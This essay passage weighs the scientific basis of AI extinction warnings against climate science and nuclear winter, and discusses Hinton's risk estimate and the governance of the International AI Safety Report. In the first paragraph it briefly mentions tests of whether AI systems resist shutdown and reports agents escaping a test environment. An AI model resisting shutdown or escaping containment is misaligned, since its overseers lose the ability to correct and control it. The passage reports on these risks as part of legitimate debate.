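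AI safety has less settled science behind its central forecast than the climate panel had. Scientists worked out the basic physics of the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, and thermometers have since recorded the warming. Researchers can test parts of the extinction warning, such as whether an AI system resists being switched off. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also showed that some systems can get out of a test environment. But researchers have no accepted way to combine such results into a probability that AI will kill everyone.

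Nuclear winter is a closer comparison. It also concerns a catastrophe that has never happened, and after more than 40 years scientists still disagree about how bad it would be. The National Academies found that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the first explosion to the effects on society, and that human behaviour dominates the first and last steps. Much the same is true of AI. But with nuclear winter, scientists can measure the physical steps in between, as when they flew through the smoke over Kuwait to find out how dark it was. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2029, nobody will be able to find one wrong number in Hinton's reasoning and correct it, and the public will have to decide again how far to trust him.

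Sagan's warning was also conditional. He described what would follow a nuclear war without predicting one, so decades without one did not refute him. Hinton could follow Ballantyne's advice and make more of his warning conditional, for example by saying what a system with certain abilities could do if nobody had tested it. This would probably get fewer headlines than "10% to 20%".

The International AI Safety Report, a research review that experts from many countries have produced since 2025, is the AI safety movement's nearest equivalent to the IPCC. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, gives it prestige that an unknown chair couldn't, but while he runs it, a scandal about him would damage both the report and the movement's second most famous scientist. The InterAcademy Council's advice to limit a chair to one assessment would be easy to apply here, and much easier before any scandal than after one.
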